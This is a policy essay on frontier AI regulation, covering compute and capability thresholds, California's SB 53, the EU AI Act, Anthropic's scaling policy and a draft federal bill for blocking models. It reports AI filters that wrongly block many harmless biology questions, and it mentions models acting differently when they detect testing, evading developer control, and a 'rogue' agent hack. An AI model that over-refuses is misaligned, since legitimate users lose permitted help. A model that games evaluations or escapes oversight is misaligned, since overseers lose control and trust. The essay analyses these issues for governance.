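OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), saying it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, without waiting for an amendment, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). So although the state has a frontier AI law with an exact trigger, a court will judge OpenAI's precautions after the fact, as it would under any vague standard.

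### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a federal law with a threshold of 10^25 operations, aimed at large developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation in November 2026, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks said that 10^25 was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models. The law would therefore burden start-ups and independent developers, who are less able than larger competitors to bear fixed costs.

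The hundredfold gap is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is less than a factor of ten below them. Both claims could be right if a few very large models are near 10^27 and most releases are much smaller. In that case, a threshold just below the largest models would not cover most of the models people use.

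Sacks is right that start-ups can reach 10^25. At the rental price and utilisation used above, such a run costs about $14 million in chip time, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Whether the law would burden that start-up depends on whether the duties apply only to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, and on how the final text defines "large". Sacks's objection is much stronger against a 10^25 threshold alone than against one with a size test. Start-ups that sell their models in the EU already face a 10^25 threshold with no size test.

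Both sides have commercial interests. Sacks's point is that a company like Anthropic can absorb compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival. But a threshold of 10^25 would also raise Anthropic's costs, because many of its models would come under duties that don't apply to them now. Venture capitalists make money when start-ups grow without such costs.

The other federal proposals have mostly kept 10^26. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used it in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, and the draft that the Center for Data Innovation discussed in August 2026 follows California's definition. CSIS found that US bills often choose a high threshold. If Congress overrides the state laws with a 10^26 threshold, the federal law will start with the same gap.

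### Who can change the number

The difficulty in changing the number is political, since every change adds or removes duties for particular companies.

American policymakers originally treated 10^26 as a placeholder. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the commerce secretary to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, with 10^26 applying until the secretary did so. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* gave a similar job to the state's Government Operations Agency, with the statutory definition as a fallback, and the July 2025 version of SB 53 gave it to the attorney general. President Trump revoked the order, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the legislature removed the attorney general's power from SB 53, so 10^26 stayed in place and no official had the power to replace it.

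#### The attorney general's power

Under the July draft, the attorney general could have issued regulations redefining "large developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. California's ordinary rulemaking process requires at least 45 days of public comment and gives an agency up to a year to finish. Developers would have had notice of each change and could have challenged it in court.

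The attorney general could not have used this power to extend the law to poorer developers or ones well behind the frontier, even after finding that they posed a substantial catastrophic risk. In that case the draft required a report to the legislature with a proposal. Under the draft, a regulator could easily have raised the threshold but would have had much more trouble lowering it to account for better training methods.

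The committee's September analysis says the changes addressed "opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the legislature weakened the bill after industry lobbying. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments were less than a week old at the September hearing.

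#### California's yearly recommendations

A yearly advisory review by the California Department of Technology replaced that power. The statute lists five criteria for the review. Three concern whether it is possible to tell early and simply who is covered, and whether the answer can be checked. The other two are input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government, and similar thresholds in international standards or federal law. The department must also align with a federal definition as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes.

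Wanting early, simple and checkable answers is a reason to use an exact number, and the duty to align is a reason to adopt whatever Congress chooses. None of the five factors concerns how well the definition identifies dangerous models. The department must consider recent evidence, but the statute's stated aim is a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the number as the largest models grow.

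This process is also slow. The department accepted public input only until June 1, 2026, so nobody could use it to comment on the Hugging Face break-in in July. New California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to make them urgent (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the legislature acts on the first report in 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the deadline for input. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the deadline would need about 1.9 × 10^25 when the bill took effect.

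Recommendations have some advantages for a developer, which can read the department's report a year before anything changes. The department also says it will publish all the input it received, with names. But lobbyists can still lobby legislators in private, and the legislature may do nothing. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law's limited reach but says its value will depend on whether the state keeps updating what counts as "frontier".

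#### The European Commission's delegated acts

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the EU's legislature authorises in advance. The reasons mentioned in the Act include algorithmic improvements, which would usually suggest a lower number, and increased hardware efficiency, which would usually suggest a higher one. The Commission can therefore move the threshold either way.

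The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts an act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that by three more. They can block the new number but cannot change it. Developers therefore get some warning, though they cannot predict whether the Commission will raise or lower the number. Companies would lobby the Commission while it drafts the act and the member states afterwards.

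The Commission can change the threshold easily but has so far kept it at 10^25, possibly because nobody wants to take responsibility for changing it. Its power to designate individual models below the threshold may make lowering the number seem less urgent, and raising it would release some developers from duties that have only just begun to apply.

#### Thresholds that move by themselves

A law could instead define its threshold as a fraction of a changing quantity, such as the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a threshold at one-tenth of that amount would cover 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028, while the number of models above any fixed threshold would grow by more each year. Officials would never have to amend the law to update the threshold, and lobbyists would have no yearly decision to influence.

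Developers would find a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run much harder to predict than a fixed one. Suppose the largest run so far used 10^27 operations, so that the threshold is 10^26. A company starts training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, expecting to have legal duties. If a competitor then finishes a run of 4 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 and the company's duties disappear, although its model is no less capable. The company might not know this had happened, because developers rarely publish their compute totals. If an outside estimate of the largest run can be wrong by a factor of three, so can the threshold. A regulator would have to collect the totals and announce the threshold, perhaps once a year.

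A relative threshold also rises whether or not the models just below it are safe. It adjusts for bigger budgets but makes the problem of better methods worse, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 provides some precedent for a law of this sort. It restricted exports of the parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted closed models less powerful than the best openly available one. A company's duties therefore depended partly on what other developers had released. This was sensible, because restricting a weaker model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. The rule was in place too briefly to show how companies would have coped.

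A threshold set in dollars also rises automatically in compute terms as chips get cheaper. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, with the dollar amounts adjusted for inflation every year. At the prices and the 30 per cent improvement assumed above, $100 million would buy about 7 × 10^25 operations at first and about 2 × 10^26 after four years. From the second year on, the cost condition would have set the effective threshold. A developer could have worked out whether it met that condition from its own bills, without knowing anything about its rivals.

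#### Covering the top few developers

A legislature can also cover a fixed number of companies instead of setting a compute threshold. In December 2026, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which targets the five fastest-moving AI companies, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*. The bill would limit the share of their computing power that these companies can use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable versions of itself. The state's emergency services office could adjust the limits every quarter.

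Such a law never covers too many companies, and the leading ones will know they are on the list. Companies near fifth place will be less certain, because their status depends on how their rivals are doing. "Fastest-moving" could refer to compute, test scores, revenue or something else, so the bill would need to specify an exact measure to make the ranking predictable. The law would not cover a sixth company, even if its model were dangerous.

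Quarterly changes would be faster than any of the other methods, perhaps too fast for developers that arrange chips and buildings years ahead. The same five companies would also return to the same office four times a year, each with a lot of money at stake.

| Method | Speed | Predictability for developers | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it | Fair: a set procedure, but the number could go up or down | The Commission during drafting, then Parliament and national governments, which can only block |
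| California's recommendations | A year or more, and only if the legislature acts | Good: early public notice | High, because every change needs a new law |
| Attorney general's regulation (removed from SB 53) | Several months to a year | Fair: public comment and court review | One office, mostly through public comment |
| Fraction of the largest run | Automatic | Poor, unless a regulator publishes the number | Low once in force; high when lawmakers choose the fraction |
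| Top five developers, with quarterly limits | Every three months | Good for the leaders, poor near fifth place | High: a few rich companies and one office |

For a threshold that only decides who must publish a framework, the European procedure looks like the best of these. It is quick enough to follow yearly changes in training, gives developers notice, and allows the threshold to move up or down. California had a similar procedure in July 2025, except that it banned extending the law downwards. A regulator could combine the European procedure with a published estimate of the largest training run, so that companies would at least know the likely basis for the next change.

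### California's November 2026 recommendations

Newsom's administration has meanwhile proposed changes that go well beyond the compute threshold. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the governor signed an executive order asking for recommendations on independent checks, shutdown powers and incident reporting. The state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on November 18. Four outside experts advised it, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

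According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, whereas SB 53 lets developers write their own. Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and develop verified ways to shut down their models. The state could cap recursive self-improvement and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power that LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls a kill switch.

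If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the baseline standards would have no compute threshold, so there would be no number to go out of date. But the state can hardly send independent testers to every company that trains a model. The legislature would need a method for choosing companies, and for testing that starts during training, that method would have to work before anyone knows what the model can do. Compute is the obvious candidate, so a threshold may well come back. The shutdown power and wider incident reporting do not have the same need for a threshold, because officials would act on something that had already happened. Those two proposals also most directly address the reason SB 53 missed the Hugging Face break-in.

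The Becker bill would cap self-improvement at a share of a company's computing power instead of a fixed amount. The cap would stay meaningful as budgets grow, because it would grow with them. Better methods can still make it outdated, since a company that doubles what it gets from each operation makes twice the progress under the same cap. Someone would also have to decide which computing jobs count as self-improvement. That is harder than deciding what counts as training, because a company's AI may write code for its next model and for its customers' products on the same machines.

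Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's first report on the definitions is due the same month, so the legislature could consider the threshold together with the larger changes. Without a two-thirds vote, however, the new rules would ordinarily not take effect until January 2028.

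## Thresholds based on what a model can do

A compute threshold goes out of date because it measures ability only indirectly. A capability threshold, which is a limit based on what a model can do, would not have this problem. If a law covered every model that can help a beginner make a nerve agent, a developer could not escape it by finding a cheaper way to train one. In Diver's terms, such a limit fits its purpose better than a compute threshold does, but it is less transparent and much harder to apply. People can disagree about what counts as help, and testing whether a model can give it may take weeks. A developer also can't know the answer before training starts, when it has to decide how well to guard the unfinished model.

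### What the statutes define

Under the EU AI Act, the 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Lawmakers never have to update this definition, because the comparison changes whenever the best models improve. But it is an odd measure of danger because it ranks models against each other. Read literally, it would cover only the few models that match the leaders, far fewer than the number trained with more than 10^25 operations. Someone also has to choose which abilities to compare, because one model may be the best at programming and another the best at biology.

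When the European Commission designates a model itself, it considers the factors in Annex XIII of the Act, such as size, benchmark results and number of users. The annex gives them no weights. One factor has an exact threshold, but it measures popularity rather than what the model can do. The Commission presumes a large effect on the EU market once a provider has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users there.

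California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things. It could give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. The law excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, so applying it means comparing the model's answers with what a library or search engine offers.

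The definition is less precise than its numbers make it seem. Deaths can be counted after an attack, but a developer has to judge the risk beforehand, and the statute doesn't say how likely the harm must be. Suppose a developer thinks its model adds one chance in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, which is below the statutory figure of 50, but the possible toll is 2,000 times that figure. Two careful lawyers could easily disagree about whether that risk is "material".

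### The companies' own thresholds

SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but requires their frameworks to describe those thresholds. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wrote that the bill's requirements would formalise what many leading companies already did. Three of those companies word their thresholds for biological and chemical weapons as follows.

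| Framework | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Enough to "significantly help" them | No baseline stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Enough to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
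| Google DeepMind, September 2025, first level | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Scenarios that the company chooses |

The baseline for comparison matters as much as the adjectives in a threshold. A new model that helps a beginner exactly as much as models anyone can already download adds nothing over those models, but it may add a great deal over the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline stops the threshold from rising as dangerous help becomes common, but a developer may then have to restrict answers that people can get elsewhere.

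The companies also have different amounts of harm in mind. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares the consequences of a novel weapon with those of COVID-19. A model could therefore be below a company's own threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under California's SB 53, whose definition starts at harm to 50 people. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and a separate compliance document addresses the SB 53 definition. If that document is what binds Anthropic under SB 53, the company can change its better-known policy without much legal consequence.

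*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or stated which model abilities would make them pause development.

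Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined one framework closely and concluded, in the words of their title, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They found that it allows OpenAI's chief executive to release systems above its own thresholds.

Both studies measured what the companies had written down, not how carefully they act. A company may test thoroughly while promising little, or promise a lot but choose the wrong tests. Both studies also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the rewritten policy still commits the company to minimum protections at its biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. At the threshold for automated AI research, it commits Anthropic to pursue goals from a published roadmap, which the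 company describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic explains that it found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid".

### How a company decides that a model has crossed the line

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. Deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 requires several choices, some of which the policy specifies more precisely than others.

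Anthropic first has to describe the danger. In its scenario, a team uses the model to design, test and spread a new weapon that would otherwise have required recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes clarify some of the vague terms. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and "a small number" means hundreds. These details make the threshold more precise, but they also exclude other possibilities, such as a model that speeds up a team that already has its specialist.

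The company then tests the model with substitutes, because nobody can run the real scenario. One substitute is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, participants wrote laboratory protocols for a virus. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page that summarises Anthropic's findings, participants with only the internet made 11.6 critical errors on average, and those with the model made 4.3. With an earlier Claude model, the average was 6.5. Mythos Preview helped a lot, though the average protocol would presumably still have failed. No particular number of errors corresponds to replacing an expert, and Anthropic relied heavily on specialists who had worked with the model. They found that it over-engineered its plans and was poor at telling feasible ones from infeasible ones.

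Trials and expert reviews are slow and involve few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later decision, notes that Anthropic depends on such labor-intensive evidence. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. An automated test is easy to repeat on each new model, and outsiders could repeat it too.

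The result also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model that solves a design problem in one attempt out of ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 96 per cent chance in thirty. If the user can recognise a good answer, a test that allows only one attempt badly understates the danger. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, it admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. The policy once called for spending 1 per cent of a model's training compute on elicitation. Since October 2024 it has called for testers to match the effort they expect from potential attackers, which they have to guess. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested than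 in ordinary use, which weakens the evidence from any test.

A margin for error is supposed to cover what the tests miss. The first version of the policy required a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and better methods add a factor of 2.8, effective compute rises nearly 13-fold a year, so a sixfold buffer lasts about eight and a half months. The sixfold figure was exact, but applying it required testers to know which score today means that a model with six times the effective compute would still be safe. Anthropic found that it could not predict this with confidence and dropped the number.

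Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose directors, have to approve only if the argument relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous. The policy requires outside review of a report only if the model has reached the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached that threshold. The trust can also ask for a review at other times.

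### Stronger safeguards when the answer was unclear

Calfee and Craswell's model predicts that a firm unsure of a limit will often leave a margin. Anthropic left such a margin when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *System card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Because the groups were small, that ratio is very uncertain. An error of ten points in each average could put the true ratio anywhere between 1.5 and 4.9.

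Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it applied its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. These include better protection against theft of the model's parameters and filters that block answers about weapons. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed under the ordinary safeguards.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it then stood, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This margin required more precaution than the thresholds alone did. Other developers also took precautions when in doubt. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it was, and in August Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning.

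The frameworks were voluntary, so no regulator could have fined these companies for deciding otherwise. Reputation and the views of employees who worry about the risk probably mattered more. The decisions are good evidence that vague thresholds can lead to extra caution, but weak evidence of how companies would respond to a legal penalty.

The caution had a drawback, which grew as the models improved. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms. Fable is the public version, with strong biology and cybersecurity filters, while Mythos, the same model, goes to vetted organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Anthropic released Fable 5, the filters sent questions they caught to an older model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews every major model, complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the filters caught a "sometimes comically"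 broad range of biology questions.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

Such filters will produce many false alarms even if they are accurate. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the filter catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others. It stops 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99 per cent of the questions it blocks are harmless. Most of the people blocked are probably students and researchers who lack the time or institutional affiliation to apply for vetted access.

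Anthropic judged that this model met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet introduced protective measures for both. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies make their decisions in the grey area before a threshold. It proposes extra warning levels for models that remove one obstacle to making a weapon without replacing the expert. These levels would make the grey area more orderly, but each would need its own tests and judgement.

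### Rewritten definitions and saturated tests

A company that writes its own threshold can change it as its models approach it, and Anthropic has revised its thresholds and tests repeatedly since 2023.

In October 2024 it stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This argument is reasonable and much the same as Kaplow's reason for using standards when a rule would soon be out of date. But outsiders could no longer compare a published score with a published limit. In the same revision, a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt became a checkpoint, which prompts more testing but no longer requires stronger safeguards.

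On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected that danger. That may be right, but the standard was more than a year old, and Anthropic changed it just before it first applied.

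The CB-2 threshold changed on May 26, 2026, two days before the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes the old wording as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it seems to set a higher bar for how much the model must help. Anthropic later wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged it to be below CB-2. Under the old wording, that statement would have come close to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

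The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to pin down. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace. In July 2026 the company added that the overall pace has to rise. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools but stays at ninefold with them, the tools have doubled the pace, because nine is three squared, but the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady pace is not a sign of it.

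*Overview*, a set of online notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that progress on an index of benchmark scores had sped up by between 1.86 and 4.3 times, depending on where the analysts placed the bend in the trend. Most of that range is above two. Anthropic attributed the gain to human research and judged the threshold not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model. The measurement did not settle the question, because a company can accept it and still dispute what caused the gain. Two months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its older research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

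A low score on an easy test can show that a model is harmless, but models that score near the maximum have saturated the test, which means it can no longer separate a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. *Section 2* of the same notes reports that Mythos Preview saturated many of the concrete tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls. The notes add that the rewritten policy puts less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on the overall level of risk.

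On biological risk, Anthropic has since placed Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It made the same judgement for Claude Opus 5 and, "with some uncertainty", for Mythos 5.1. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

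In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold and acted as if it had. In 2026, it was unsure whether its models had crossed CB-2 and treated them as below it. This looks like a loosening, but crossing CB-2 would commit Anthropic to less than one might expect. It promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use, and it recommends much tougher security at that level only for the industry as a whole. Since Anthropic already applies some protections for both thresholds, its incentive to stay below CB-2 is probably weaker than the wording suggests.

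These revisions don't show bad faith. Some added thresholds, and others gave the trust more power over outside reviews. The company also published each change and usually its reasons. SB 53 similarly requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the statute holds a company to its current promises but lets it replace them without any official's approval. A regulator that wanted capability thresholds to last would have to write them itself, or at least approve changes.

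### The blocking test in Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI models (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill based on this proposal. The draft would use compute to decide which models it covers, and would let the government stop any of them that met a test of danger.

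Anthropic's name does not appear in the 37-page draft bill, and *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) treated the authorship as unconfirmed. But according to *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026), a company spokesperson told reporters that the bill represented Anthropic's proposals.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's test for suspending a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, involve more harm than the minimum in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and come from a biological weapon, a model escaping its developer's control, or a cyberattack. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for 45 days at first. No other agency could suspend a model.

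In SB 53 that minimum helps determine what a company must plan for and report, while here it limits what the government can do. If the minimum is too high, officials hear about fewer incidents under a reporting law, and under a blocking law they can't act. The Hugging Face break-in did far too little damage to meet the test, although a court might have inferred from it that something worse was close.

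The word "imminent" may restrict the government more than the numbers do. Suppose a model has a one-in-100 chance, over the next two years, of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000, but it would be hard to call the attack imminent. A model that someone is about to use in an attack likely to kill 60 people would easily meet the test.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or to the independent evaluators who test the models. It would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not require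 the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

Calvin's point is fair, though the court would already have found an imminent risk of serious harm before weighing anything else. The more practical problem is that the draft sets a minimum for the harm but does not appear to direct the court to lower the required probability as the harm grows. If a suspension costs $1 billion and the possible damage is also $1 billion, the suspension is worthwhile only when the damage is nearly certain. If the possible damage is $100 billion, a chance above 1 per cent is enough.

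Critics also objected to who would supply the evidence. Evaluators would assess developers every 180 days and could take payment from them, as long as the amount did not depend on the result. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, includes standards and licensing for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, as Hashim describes it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Agencies normally clarify a vague test over time with guidance and rules, but under this draft only court decisions could do that, and there might be very few.

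*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a post in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics. Cimino called the power to halt a model substantial and thought the need to guard against its abuse justified a meaningful standard in court. He compared the power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said that the harm thresholds came directly from Californian law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

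Mowshowitz answered that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers that a court can weigh, while a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible. He also pointed out that the labour secretary can get a temporary order against an imminently dangerous workplace without giving notice. He wants officials to be able to take a model down and argue about it afterwards. He says the government has already done something like this with Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

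That episode supports both sides. It shows why a company would want a high and fairly exact standard, since officials with wide discretion may use it for reasons that have little to do with risk. It also suggests that the government will improvise a procedure if no formal one exists. A lower standard for a short suspension and a higher one for extending it would partly address both concerns. Cimino promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that override state law, but on the blocking test he offered only to continue the dialogue.

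## Ways to combine an exact trigger with open-ended judgment

Anthropic's draft bill would cover models above a compute threshold and have a court decide which of them are too dangerous. Most frontier AI laws similarly combine an exact test with someone's judgment. They differ in who makes the judgment, what evidence that person sees, and how much a developer gains by staying just below the threshold.

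### The European presumption

In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue for an exception. Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets the developer's notification include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission decides whether the arguments are good enough and must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

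The best candidates would be models whose compute overstates their ability, such as one merged from three smaller models and only slightly better than any of them. Developers of ordinary models may also have an argument, because the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations is no longer among them if the largest runs now use about 10^27 operations, as Sacks estimated. If many developers won on this argument, the Commission would have good evidence that its threshold was out of date.

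Trying to rebut the presumption may not be worthwhile, though. Suppose the duties cost $16 million over the year that a model is on sale, the evidence for an exception costs $4 million, and the Commission takes four months to decide. Article 52 doesn't suspend the duties in the meantime, so winning saves only about $10.7 million, and the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is better than 37 per cent. The developer is also supposed to submit its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training starts, in which case it would have to rely on forecasts about the model. A chip foundry can more easily rebut the American presumption, because it can point to a transistor count, while a European developer has to persuade officials that a risk is absent.

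The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider only after six months, and only with new reasons.

The designation power should discourage developers from stopping just short of the limit, but probably not by much. In the invented example of a limit that costs $16 million to exceed, every developer that wanted a model up to 1.58 times the limit stopped there. If a developer that stops still has a one-in-four chance of designation, those that want a model up to 1.49 times the limit still stop. With a three-in-four chance, those that want one up to 1.26 times the limit still stop.

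The Commission does not seem to have announced any designation below the threshold or any successful rebuttal. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old, and it began by requesting information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that they went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. These requests partly fix a weakness of self-notification, since officials can send one to a developer that has never notified them of anything.

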